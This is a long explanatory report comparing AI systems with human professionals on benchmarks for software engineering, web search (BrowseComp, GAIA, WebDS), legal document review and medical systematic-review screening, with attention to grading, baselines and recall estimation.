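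The choice of grader also strongly affects estimates of how long a task an AI system can handle. METR calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when the tests graded the work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These figures are rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take similar amounts of time, so METR had to extrapolate.

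Datacurve and METR used different benchmarks and measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Datacurve found that tests mostly err by rejecting good solutions, which would make AI scores too low. METR found that maintainers accept far fewer solutions than the tests do, which would make the scores too high. A repair can meet every requirement in the issue and still be too clumsy to merge. Correcting for faulty tests gives a better estimate of how often the code works, while METR's study estimates how often maintainers would merge it.

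METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed the tests, but OpenAI's audit, published weeks before, had found dozens of tasks where the tests reject good work. METR checked 31 failed changes on 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one issue. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results, but the sample was small and not random.

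The study does not show that professionals write better code than AI agents. The human pull requests had already been reviewed, and their authors had usually had the chance to improve them, while each agent had one attempt and no feedback, so METR warns against a direct comparison. It also thinks that better prompting might solve many of the code quality problems. However, the agents benefited because the maintainers ignored missing tests, although they would normally expect a contributor to include tests.

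The results are also old for this field. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and METR says more recent models might perform differently. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench benchmark provides some evidence on this. Its "tasteful solve rate" counts only solutions that work and have good code. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first with 33 tasteful solutions each, according to Snorkel AI (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 was next at 30.5%, more than four points behind. Only 13 tasks had a tasteful solution from all three leaders, while 55 had one from at least one of them. By this benchmark's standard, code quality was therefore still a problem for much newer models, and the tasks they did well varied considerably from model to model.

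### Newer benchmarks

Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, tries to avoid the main faults of the SWE-bench family. *DeepSWE* describes 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. Each task was written from scratch, and the projects never merged the solutions, so there is no official repair for a model to memorise. The tests are also new, and Epoch AI explains that they check what the program does and let the system choose how to write it. In Datacurve's audit, the tests wrongly accepted 0.3% of trials and wrongly rejected 1.1%, so the correction for grading errors is less than one point.

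DeepSWE's tasks are also larger. VentureBeat reports that the reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, while the instructions are less than half as long. One task is to extend ABS, a small programming language that can already select a range of items from a list, so that a programmer can also take, say, every second item in that range. Short instructions like these are closer to the way people delegate work than a long list of requirements is. But few of the tasks involve tracking down a bug or reorganising existing code, and none are in Java or C++, which many companies use.

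In May 2026, GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%. By November, the best score on a revised version, DeepSWE 1.1, was 79.0%. The table shows four of the eight highest results:

| Model | Pass rate | Who ran the test |
|---|---:|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta, its developer |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve |

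These figures come from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects published results. The order of the four models is not reliable. Datacurve runs every model four times in the same simple scaffold, while the developers chose their own settings and did not all name their scaffold. The margins of error are also about as large as the differences between the scores. Datacurve's June leaderboard, reposted in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), listed Claude Fable 5 at 70% (±4 points) and GPT-5.5 at 67% (±6 points). Like SWE-bench, the leaderboard compares AI systems with one another, not with professionals.

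Terminal-Bench covers work that surrounds the code itself, such as setting up software and running it from the command line. By June 2026, the best models scored between 82.7% and 88.0% on version 2.1, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Version 4.0 is much harder. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 and 42.0% on version 4.0, according to Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications. The score fell because the tasks changed, so a score of 84% does not show that a system can do 84% of a professional's terminal work.

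Models also improved quickly on the new version. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 57.9% in September 2026.

ProgramBench, from researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, requires an AI system to build a whole program. The agent can run a finished program and read its documentation, but it cannot see the code. It must write a new program that responds to every input in the same way. The 200 targets range from entr, a small tool that runs a command whenever a file changes, to ffmpeg, a large tool that converts audio and video. ProgramBench tests software design, which SWE-bench leaves out because somebody else has already designed the software in its tasks. However, the agent still has a working example of exactly what the program should do, which a client can rarely provide.

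*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that no model had fully reproduced any of the programs by June 2026. When a program counted as solved if it passed at least 95% of its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, solving 6 of 200 (3%). Several stronger models have come out since, so the current figure may well be higher. The low scores also reflect a strict standard. A program as large as ffmpeg is the work of many people over many years, and a single professional would be unlikely to reproduce it either.

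ITBench-AA, from IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests another part of the job, keeping existing systems running. For each of 59 incidents, the AI system reads the alerts, error messages and measurements and has to find every underlying cause. If it misses one, it scores zero for that incident. In one case, seven alerts about high error rates were all caused by a person taking servers offline for maintenance. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result in the same mid-2026 article, 46.7%.

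Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark of 34 tasks that allows the agent 20 hours for each. One task is to rewrite git, which most developers use to track changes to their code, in the programming language Zig.

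## Finding hard-to-find answers on the web

A computer can check a short factual answer even more easily than a program, so researchers have built web search tests that work much like coding benchmarks, with a reference answer in place of the automated tests. On BrowseComp, a well-known example, AI systems now do far better than the people OpenAI paid to try it, though those people were not professional searchers.

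### How a search agent works

Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a web page that collects results from the test, reprints one of the test's questions, which is to name the teams in a soccer match played between 1990 and 1994. The match had a Brazilian referee, four yellow cards (two for each side, with only one of the four in the first half), and four substitutions, including one for an injury in the first 25 minutes. Typing these details into a search engine is unlikely to help, because match reports don't describe games in those words.

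A search agent starts by splitting the question into clues and choosing one that narrows the search. Few matches outside South America have a Brazilian referee, so that clue is more useful than the four yellow cards, which are common. The 1990 and 1994 World Cups both fall in the right period, so the agent could sensibly start by searching for their matches with Brazilian referees. The search tool returns a list of pages with a short extract from each, and the agent opens the promising ones. It then looks up a report of each match and compares it with the other clues. If no match fits, the agent tries other tournaments. Once a match seems to fit, the agent checks the remaining clues, ideally in a second source, and answers. Here the answer is Ireland and Romania, who met at the 1990 World Cup.

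The language model writes the queries and chooses what to read, while the scaffold runs each search and adds the results to the model's input. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search can fill that space with useless pages. Many scaffolds therefore summarise or delete old results. According to Steel.dev, managing the text this way raised the BrowseComp score of GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, from 52.0% to 67.5%. It also allows very long searches, such as those by MiroThinker 1.0, an agent that can use its tools up to 600 times.

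### BrowseComp and its human trial

In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions on subjects such as sport, entertainment, science and history. The question writers, whom OpenAI calls trainers, worked backwards from facts they already knew, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. For the soccer question, a trainer could have opened a report of Ireland against Romania and turned its details into clues. Anyone who has the answer can check it in a few minutes, but finding it may mean reading dozens of reports.

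The trainers had to write questions that another person could not answer within ten minutes, and they revised or dropped those that proved too easy. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that they also confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's search agent Deep Research could answer the questions.

To find out how hard the questions were for people, OpenAI had trainers attempt 1,255 of them without help from AI. No trainer worked on a question they had written. The trainers found an answer to 29.2% of the questions and usually gave up on the others after about two hours. Of those answers, 86.4% matched the reference answer. An AI system gets credit only for answers that match, so the comparable human score is 86.4% of 29.2%, or about 25%.

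Deep Research scored 51.5%, about twice as high, although OpenAI had trained it for this kind of task. At the time, GPT-4o scored only 1.9% even with browsing, and o1 scored 9.9% without web access.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Steel.dev lists 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 90.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September, gives that model 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 87.4%. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 and measured a similar 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%. That range also includes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so the order of the leading models means little.

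The scaffold and the search service can affect the score much more than the choice between two leading models. OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.4. Parallel, a company that sells web search to AI developers, ran the same model in its own scaffold with at most 25 searches and page visits per question. The model scored between 40% and 53%, depending on which company's search service it used. Even the lowest score is well above the trainers' 25%.

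GPT-6 Astra's answers were also more reliable than the trainers'. At least 91.5% matched the reference, compared with 86.4% of the answers trainers were confident enough to submit. This is an improvement on the early browsing models, which, according to Weights & Biases, were often highly confident in wrong answers.

### From trainers to professional searchers

OpenAI's trainers were paid to write and attempt test questions, not to find information for clients. A patent searcher or newspaper researcher may know specialised databases, have years of practice and recognise a dead end sooner. But to match GPT-6 Astra, they would have to be right more than three and a half times as often as the trainers. GPT-6 Astra would probably still outperform professionals, but the trial cannot show by how much.

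The way trainers selected the questions also makes people look worse than they would on a random set of difficult questions. Suppose a person and an AI system can each answer 700 out of 1,000 questions, and the person answers 600 of those 700 within ten minutes. A test writer who discards those 600 keeps 400, of which the person can answer 100, or 25%. If which questions the system can answer is unrelated to which ones people find easy, it can still answer about 280 of the 400, or 70%, even though the person and the system did equally well on the full set.

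BrowseComp's questions were selected to be hard for AI systems as well as for people, but those systems dated from early 2025 and were much weaker than 2026 models. The trial therefore shows that current systems are better than the trainers at this unusual kind of question, but its numbers are not a guide to everyday searches.

Clients rarely ask for one obscure fact with a list of odd clues. They may want a summary of a subject, an opinion on which of two sources to trust, or every relevant document, and a test with one right answer per question cannot measure how well someone does these tasks. Someone who wanted to identify the soccer match could tell the searcher where he had seen it. Everyone who attempts a BrowseComp question knows that an answer exists, while a professional often has to decide that the information is not there and that further searching would waste the client's money.

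The test's age is another reason for caution. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the questions and answers have since spread through papers, leaderboards and logs. An agent may therefore come across them during a search.

### Separating the model from the search engine

When an agent misses an answer, the model may have searched badly, or the search engine may have failed to return the right page. Some evidence suggests that reading the pages is easier than finding them. Deep Research solved some BrowseComp questions every time but never solved others, even in 64 attempts. When researchers gave it the answers to questions it had never solved, it could find supporting evidence for most of them.

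The live web is a poor place to investigate this further, because pages and search rankings keep changing. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They kept 830 of the original questions, after student annotators checked that documents in the collection supported every clue and led to the answer. On average, the collection has six such documents for each question, along with 76 that look relevant but don't help.

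Because the documents were fixed, the researchers could change the retriever, the part of a search engine that picks documents for a query, without changing anything else. They compared several retrievers. One was BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns queries and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can connect "footballer" with "soccer player". Each search returned five documents, and the model received only the opening of each.

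| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |

Replacing BM25 with the better retriever raised GPT-5's score by 14 percentage points and more than doubled the scores of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 also needed 1.5 fewer searches per question.

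But the model matters at least as much. With the same retriever, GPT-5 answered twice as many questions as GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so its low score came mostly from failing to find those documents.

GPT-5 was better at finding the supporting documents partly because it kept searching and changed its queries. When the researchers entered each full question as a single query, the first 100 results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B contained 47.7% of the supporting documents. GPT-5 used the same retriever and document collection, and retrieved 79.0% in about 22 searches with five results each. Since it looked at a similar number of results, most of the difference must come from better queries.

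The collection is tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues enlarged it to almost 9.8 million documents and found that the better retriever still led to better answers, but they tested this with only two weak models. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* presents a harder alternative, in which agents search tens of millions of Wikipedia documents to answer similar questions.

These experiments also complicate the comparison with OpenAI's trainers. The trainers had no AI assistance, while companies that report AI scores can choose a search service built for agents. Some of the AI system's lead may therefore come from better search tools, which a person could use too. Testing professionals and agents with the same retriever would show whether it does, but Chen and colleagues tested only AI systems. A fair test of professionals would also need to include the specialised databases they use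 at work.

### Tests on which people led

GAIA, a benchmark from 2023, has questions that are simple for people but take several steps. One of the easiest is to find how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the smaller figure, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which member spent the least time in space.

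Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, reported that people answered 92% of the 466 questions correctly. GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser) answered 15% correctly, even though the researchers chose the plugins by hand to suit each question. People took about 6 minutes to answer the simplest questions and 17 minutes to answer the most complex.

That 92% is a generous baseline. It comes from the annotators who checked the questions before publication. When they disagreed about an answer and the cause was not just someone's mistake, the researchers repaired or removed the question. Only 68% of the questions were kept unchanged. Questions that people tended to misread were therefore less likely to stay in GAIA, whereas BrowseComp's trainers deliberately kept questions that people could not answer quickly. Most of GAIA's annotators had a university degree, but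 they were not professional searchers.

AI systems have since caught up with them. Deep Research scored 67.4% at its launch in early 2025, according to Steel.dev. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*'s independent tests that year on the 165 public questions, Claude Opus 4 scored highest, with 64.8% at a cost of about $4 per question. By June 2026, the top entry on the official GAIA leaderboard had reached 93.4% on the questions with private answers.

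GAIA sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, and *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) gives the human and GPT-4 results for each:

| Level | People, 2023 | GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | Best system, June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (easiest) | 93.9% | 30.3% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 9.7% | 91.8% |
| 3 (hardest) | 87.3% | 0% | 87.8% |

The system is ahead only at the easiest level and practically equal at the other two. With about 300 private questions, an overall lead of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance. GAIA's questions are also neater than most requests from a client. A successor described in Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* adds unclear instructions, time limits and conditions that change during the task.

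The human baseline in *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of data work on the web, is closer to a professional one. The 870 tasks, spread across 29 websites, involve finding data, analysing it and sometimes acting on the result. In one task, the agent has to download a file from the US public health agency, calculate the average number of people who fell ill in each period and post the result on Reddit. Six people with data science experience attempted a random selection of the tasks, with the same websites and tools as the agents and up to 30 minutes per task. They succeeded about 90% of the time. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 15% for the agent Browser Use, while its detailed results give 12.9% or 13.2%, depending on the model.

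The people had one advantage, because they attempted only tasks with a reference answer, while the agents also attempted open-ended ones. This cannot explain most of the gap. In a later run with GPT-5.1, Browser Use scored 22.2% overall and only 38.1% on the easiest tasks, which involve a single website and no actions such as posting or buying. Grading errors cannot explain most of the gap either, since the language model's grades for the agents matched those of human reviewers on 93% of 400 sampled attempts.

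Many of the failures came from simple mistakes rather than difficult analysis. One agent needed the American Public Transportation Association but went to the website of the American Physical Therapy Association. Another repeated the same search for dozens of steps even though the website had not applied its filter. The scaffold made a large difference here too. GPT-4o completed 1.0% of the tasks in a basic scaffold and 12.9% in Browser Use.

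GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so the 22.2% is probably out of date. Browser Use, the company behind the agent, has since run Claude Fable 5 on 100 web tasks from its own benchmark. The agent passed 80 of them, averaging just under seven minutes per task, and four of the 20 failures came from exceeding a 30-minute limit. Those tasks differ from the ones in the WebDS test, so the result does not show whether a current agent would beat the six people who took it.

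## Searches that must find everything in medicine, law and science

A BrowseComp question is finished once someone finds the answer, but many professional searchers have to find every relevant document. They can't tell from the documents they have found how many they have missed. AI systems have beaten people at two parts of this work, screening long lists of documents and answering research questions, but there is much less evidence about complete searches.

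### How professionals search

A systematic review gathers all the research on a narrow question and combines the results. Suppose the question is whether bisphosphonates, a group of bone-strengthening drugs, prevent fractures in children. A librarian often helps to write the database query, which might begin like this:

```
(bisphosphonate* OR alendronate) AND (fracture* OR "broken bone") AND (child* OR adolescen*)
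```

The asterisk allows any ending, so `child*` also finds "children" and "childhood". Each extra synonym brings in more relevant studies and more irrelevant ones. The query may return thousands of records. Two reviewers usually screen these separately, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full text of what remains. They publish the query and the number of records they rejected at each stage, so readers can judge what may be missing.

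Lawyers do similar work before a trial. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents the other side requests, which can mean searching millions of emails. Patent searchers look for earlier descriptions of an invention, and a single document they miss can later invalidate the patent.

### Estimating what a search missed

Searchers rarely know the total number of relevant documents, but they can estimate it by running two separate searches and comparing the results. Suppose search A finds 60 relevant documents, search B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. Search A therefore found 40 of B's 50 documents, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the relevant documents, there must be 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 of them:

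estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (60 × 50) ÷ 40 = 75

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different documents, so they probably missed about five.

This works only if the searches are independent, meaning that a document found by one search is no more likely than the rest to be found by the second. Real searches rarely meet this condition, because two searchers tend to think of the same words. Suppose there are really 150 relevant documents, and half of them use terms that neither searcher tried. The overlap and the estimate of 75 stay the same, but search A's recall is 40%, not 80%. An AI system and a librarian who use the same database can miss the same documents in this way.

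Another method is to check a random sample of the documents that the search did not return. Suppose a search finds 300 relevant documents and leaves out 100,000 others. A reviewer reads 1,000 of those and finds two relevant ones, which suggests that the search missed 200 and had a recall of 60%. If the reviewer had found one, the estimate would be 75%, and if three, 50%. When relevant documents are rare, only a very large sample gives a firm answer.

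### Lawyers who thought they had found enough

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the best-known measurement of professional recall. It studied nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries for IBM's search system STAIRS and sent the results to the lawyers, who could ask for any number of further searches. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

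Blair and Maron then took samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find more relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their searches had missed them. On the 40 requests used for the measurement, average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%. The recall figure is a maximum, because the samples left out the rest of the collection.

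Nobody could predict all the words that useful documents would contain, so the searches missed many of them. The searches still looked successful because most of the documents the lawyers saw were relevant. For five of the requests, the lawyers also ran their own searches. Their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Salton (1986) argued in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* that the searchers could have raised their recall, if they had accepted lower precision, by broadening their queries with methods such as cutting off word endings and adding synonyms or more general terms. This is a fair objection to treating 20% as a limit on what people can do, but it doesn't explain why experienced lawyers believed they had already passed 75%.

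The software is now forty years old, so the 20% figure is not a useful baseline for today's lawyers. But people may still overestimate how much they find. In a 2009 experiment by Dostert and Kelly, most participants thought they had found just over half of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 7%.

### Legal review with and without software

In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) tested whether reading every document is the best way to avoid missing relevant ones. They used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search tests run by the US standards agency NIST. The collection contained 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and volunteers had written mock legal requests for the test.

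A team from the University of Waterloo handled four of the requests. The team searched for documents and marked them as relevant or not, and a program learned from these decisions which documents to show next. A legal search firm called H5 handled a fifth request with a large set of very specific queries. On average, the teams read 1.9% of the collection per request. For comparison, law students or professional document reviewers judged samples of about 7,000 documents without such software. Grossman and Cormack used the results to estimate how well these reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

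| Subject of the request | Manual reviewers | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under a certain accounting rule | Students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
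| Football and betting on it | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall is not statistically significant, although the software-assisted teams had much higher recall on two of the three requests that professionals reviewed.

The 5% precision can result from a fairly low error rate rather than gross carelessness. By these figures, only about 2,500 of the 836,165 documents were relevant to the first request. If reviewers wrongly accept just over 4% of the others, they add about 36,000 irrelevant documents to the roughly 1,900 relevant ones they find.

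Many of the professionals' mistakes were oversights. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the reviewers had rejected for the last two requests in the table, and judged 65% clearly relevant and only 4% debatable. A professional reviewer marked one message as irrelevant to the request about destroying documents, even though its sender planned to be shredding until 11 in the morning.

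Cormack was on the Waterloo team, and the article covers only the two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat manual review. It therefore shows that good software-assisted review can beat ordinary manual review, but not that it usually does. It also gives little evidence about AI working alone, because people at Waterloo had read every document the team submitted.

### When experts disagree about relevance

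All these scores depend on someone deciding which documents are relevant, and experts often disagree. Researchers measure agreement between two assessors by overlap, which is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. If one assessor picks four documents and another picks three, with two in common, they have picked five different documents, so the overlap is 2/5, or 40%.

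Grossman and Cormack describe a study by Ellen Voorhees in which three professional assessors judged the same documents on 49 subjects. The overlap between any two assessors was 42% to 49%. Voorhees concluded that a search system could hardly be expected to exceed 65% precision at 65% recall, because people agreed with one another only that much.

Lawyers did no better in a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot. Two teams of professional reviewers read the same 5,000 documents from a government inquiry into the merger of Verizon and MCI, and their overlap was 28%. One team had a recall of 77.1% when measured against a reference standard in which a senior lawyer had settled the teams' disagreements. The same decisions had a recall of only 48.8% when measured against the documents that the company had originally given the government.

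A reference standard made by people can also hide an AI system's advantage. If the system finds a relevant document that the experts overlooked, the document counts as a mistake and lowers the system's precision. But a system may also score higher than people because it has learned the habits of whoever made the standard.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in tests of embedding models, the same kind of program as the better retriever in BrowseComp-Plus. Human annotators attempted small samples from 16 datasets and averaged 77.6%, which would have placed them fourth among 13 models, the best of which scored 80.1%. The annotators were experienced in language technology but weren't professional searchers.

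The part closest to searching was reranking, in which annotators decided which documents on a short list were relevant to a query. For English texts, people scored 87.2% and the best model 96.4% on a measure that rewards putting relevant documents near the top. The annotators agreed fairly well, so the model's lead is some evidence of better performance. However, people could only mark a document as relevant or not, while a model could put a doubtful one in the middle of the list. The task also did not require anyone to find documents that were not on the list.

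Results were much less clear for sorting scientific papers into subjects, a task on which two annotators agreed no better than chance. El Assadi and colleagues warn that a model can look superhuman on such a task by reproducing patterns in the labels. People did far better than every model at judging whether two Arabic sentences had similar meanings, scoring 67.5% against 40.9%.

### Screening studies for medical reviews

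Medicine has the most direct comparisons between people and language models, and most of them test screening. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity" and also report specificity, the share of irrelevant records that the screener correctly rejects.

Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested a system called otto-SR on 32,357 records from five published reviews. They compared it with researchers who had graduate-level training and worked in pairs, as reviewers normally do.

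| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| People | 81.7% | 98.1% |

If 50 of 10,000 records were relevant, then at these rates otto-SR would miss about two of them and the people about nine. Each would also let through roughly 200 irrelevant records, so the system's better recall would require almost no extra reading. The system also copied data out of the studies more accurately than the people did (93.1% against 79.7%).

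According to a UBC Wiki page, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extracting data, and the tool had not been publicly released in 2026. Both models are now old, and the lack of a public release makes the results harder for others to check.

The comparison between otto-SR and people covered screening and data extraction, although the abstract that Price (2025) reposted in June describes the system as supporting a review "from initial search to analysis". Both started from records that earlier searches had collected, so neither could find a study that those searches had missed. For example, if those searches had found 80% of the relevant studies, a screener with 96.7% sensitivity would end up with only about 77% of all relevant studies.

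The reference standard was the original reviewers' decision after reading the full text, which could also be wrong. In another part of the study, Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful medical reviews, and two people checked every discrepancy. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been published since the original reviews, so the difference gives only a rough idea of how often reviewers miss studies. The updated data made the main result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in another.

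A test with an unrealistically high share of relevant records can overstate precision. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* compares six models with human researchers on records from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, the best sensitivity was 100% for the models and 77.5% for people, and the best precision was 92.7% for the models and 91.1% for people. On 119,695 records from realistic searches, the best combinations of model and instructions from that test had sensitivity between 75.6% and 100%, but their precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%.

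The models' precision fell because relevant records were rarer in the larger set, not because the models had become worse at judging relevance. Suppose a screener accepts every relevant record and 10% of the irrelevant ones. In a set with 400 of each, it accepts 400 relevant records and 40 irrelevant ones, so its precision is 91%. In a set with 50 relevant records and 9,950 irrelevant ones, it accepts 50 relevant records and 995 irrelevant ones, so its precision is below 5%. The human figures came from the balanced set, and people's precision would probably also have fallen on the larger one.

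The choice of reference standard also matters here. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on screening studies for a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The model accepted every study that the human reviewers eventually included. Of the records that people had accepted from the title and abstract alone, it accepted between 58% and 100%, depending on the batch. Reviewers often keep a doubtful record at that stage so that they can read the whole paper. Rejecting it may save time or risk missing a relevant study. The final list of studies cannot show which, because it depends on the same reviewers' judgment.

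Newer publications still report large differences between models. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, from August 2026, reports recall of at least 90% for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash when they screened titles and abstracts for five reviews. Qwen 2.5 reached only 77% to 89%, although it excluded more irrelevant records than the other two. One of the reviews had 20 eligible studies, so missing a single study lowered recall by five percentage points. All three models are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

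A search that accepts more documents isn't necessarily better. For a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, GPT-4o accepted 52 full reports and people accepted 18 from the same records, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*. After merging reports of the same trial, the reviewers had 13 studies.

### Finding answers in scientific papers

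*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which the AI also did the searching. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, developed the agent, PaperQA2. It writes its own keyword queries, follows citations between papers, summarises useful passages and answers from those summaries. It can change its query if the first search finds too little. A version that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps was significantly less accurate.

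The test had 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. The question writers chose facts that appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science each answered some of the questions. They had about a week and could use any online tools and their institutions' journal subscriptions. They earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on their performance.

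PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all the questions correctly and the people 67.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the questions they did answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the people 73.8%. Skarlinski and colleagues call this second figure precision, though it concerns answers rather than retrieved documents. PaperQA2's advantage was that it more often gave no answer instead of a wrong one. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 78 and get 12 wrong, while a person would answer about 92 and get 24 wrong.

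"Superhuman" here means better than the average of nine people, and their scores varied enough that one or two may have matched the agent. The result is also two years old and comes from an agent that ran on models such as GPT-4 Turbo, so it is a poor guide to what a current agent can do.

The questions each needed one fact from one paper, as BrowseComp questions do, so they don't measure whether the agent can find everything. A second experiment, which comes a little closer to measuring this, had PaperQA2 search the literature for claims that contradicted those in 93 biology papers. It reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts confirmed 70% of them. That figure measures precision but doesn't show how many contradictions the agent missed.

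### Answering legal research questions

*VLAIR* (2025), published in October by the AI testing company Vals, compares ChatGPT and three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers whose work included legal research for clients. Large law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, along with model answers. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool that didn't include generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

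The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%, according to a press release from Alexi on Business Wire for the lawyers' figure. The lawyers outscored the products on four of the ten question types, particularly where the answer depended on context or on weighing the law of several jurisdictions.

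Vals also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, and that where the lawyers did better, they won by an average of 9 points. These margins are hard to reconcile with the overall scores, which are safer to use. If the margins applied to all the questions, the products would lead by about 21 points overall, rather than 5 to 9.

The products looked up sources and answered questions, but nobody measured what share of the relevant cases and laws they had found. Only one question required a search of all 50 states, and everyone struggled with it. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but relied on a few public sources instead of citing the laws themselves.

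The test also favoured the AI products in some ways. The questions named the jurisdiction to search, which lawyers often have to decide themselves, and nobody could ask the client for more information. Vals suggests that the lawyers may have lost marks because their shorter answers, which clients might prefer, left out parts of the reference answer.

The choice of products may have had a larger effect. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Several of the best-known companies did not take part. The published scores show that some AI products can beat experienced lawyers at self-contained research questions, but they may overstate how well legal AI products perform overall.

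### Letting models judge relevance

Expert judgments are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models to judge relevance. This could make it much cheaper to compare AI systems with professional searchers, but it could also bias the results in favor of AI.

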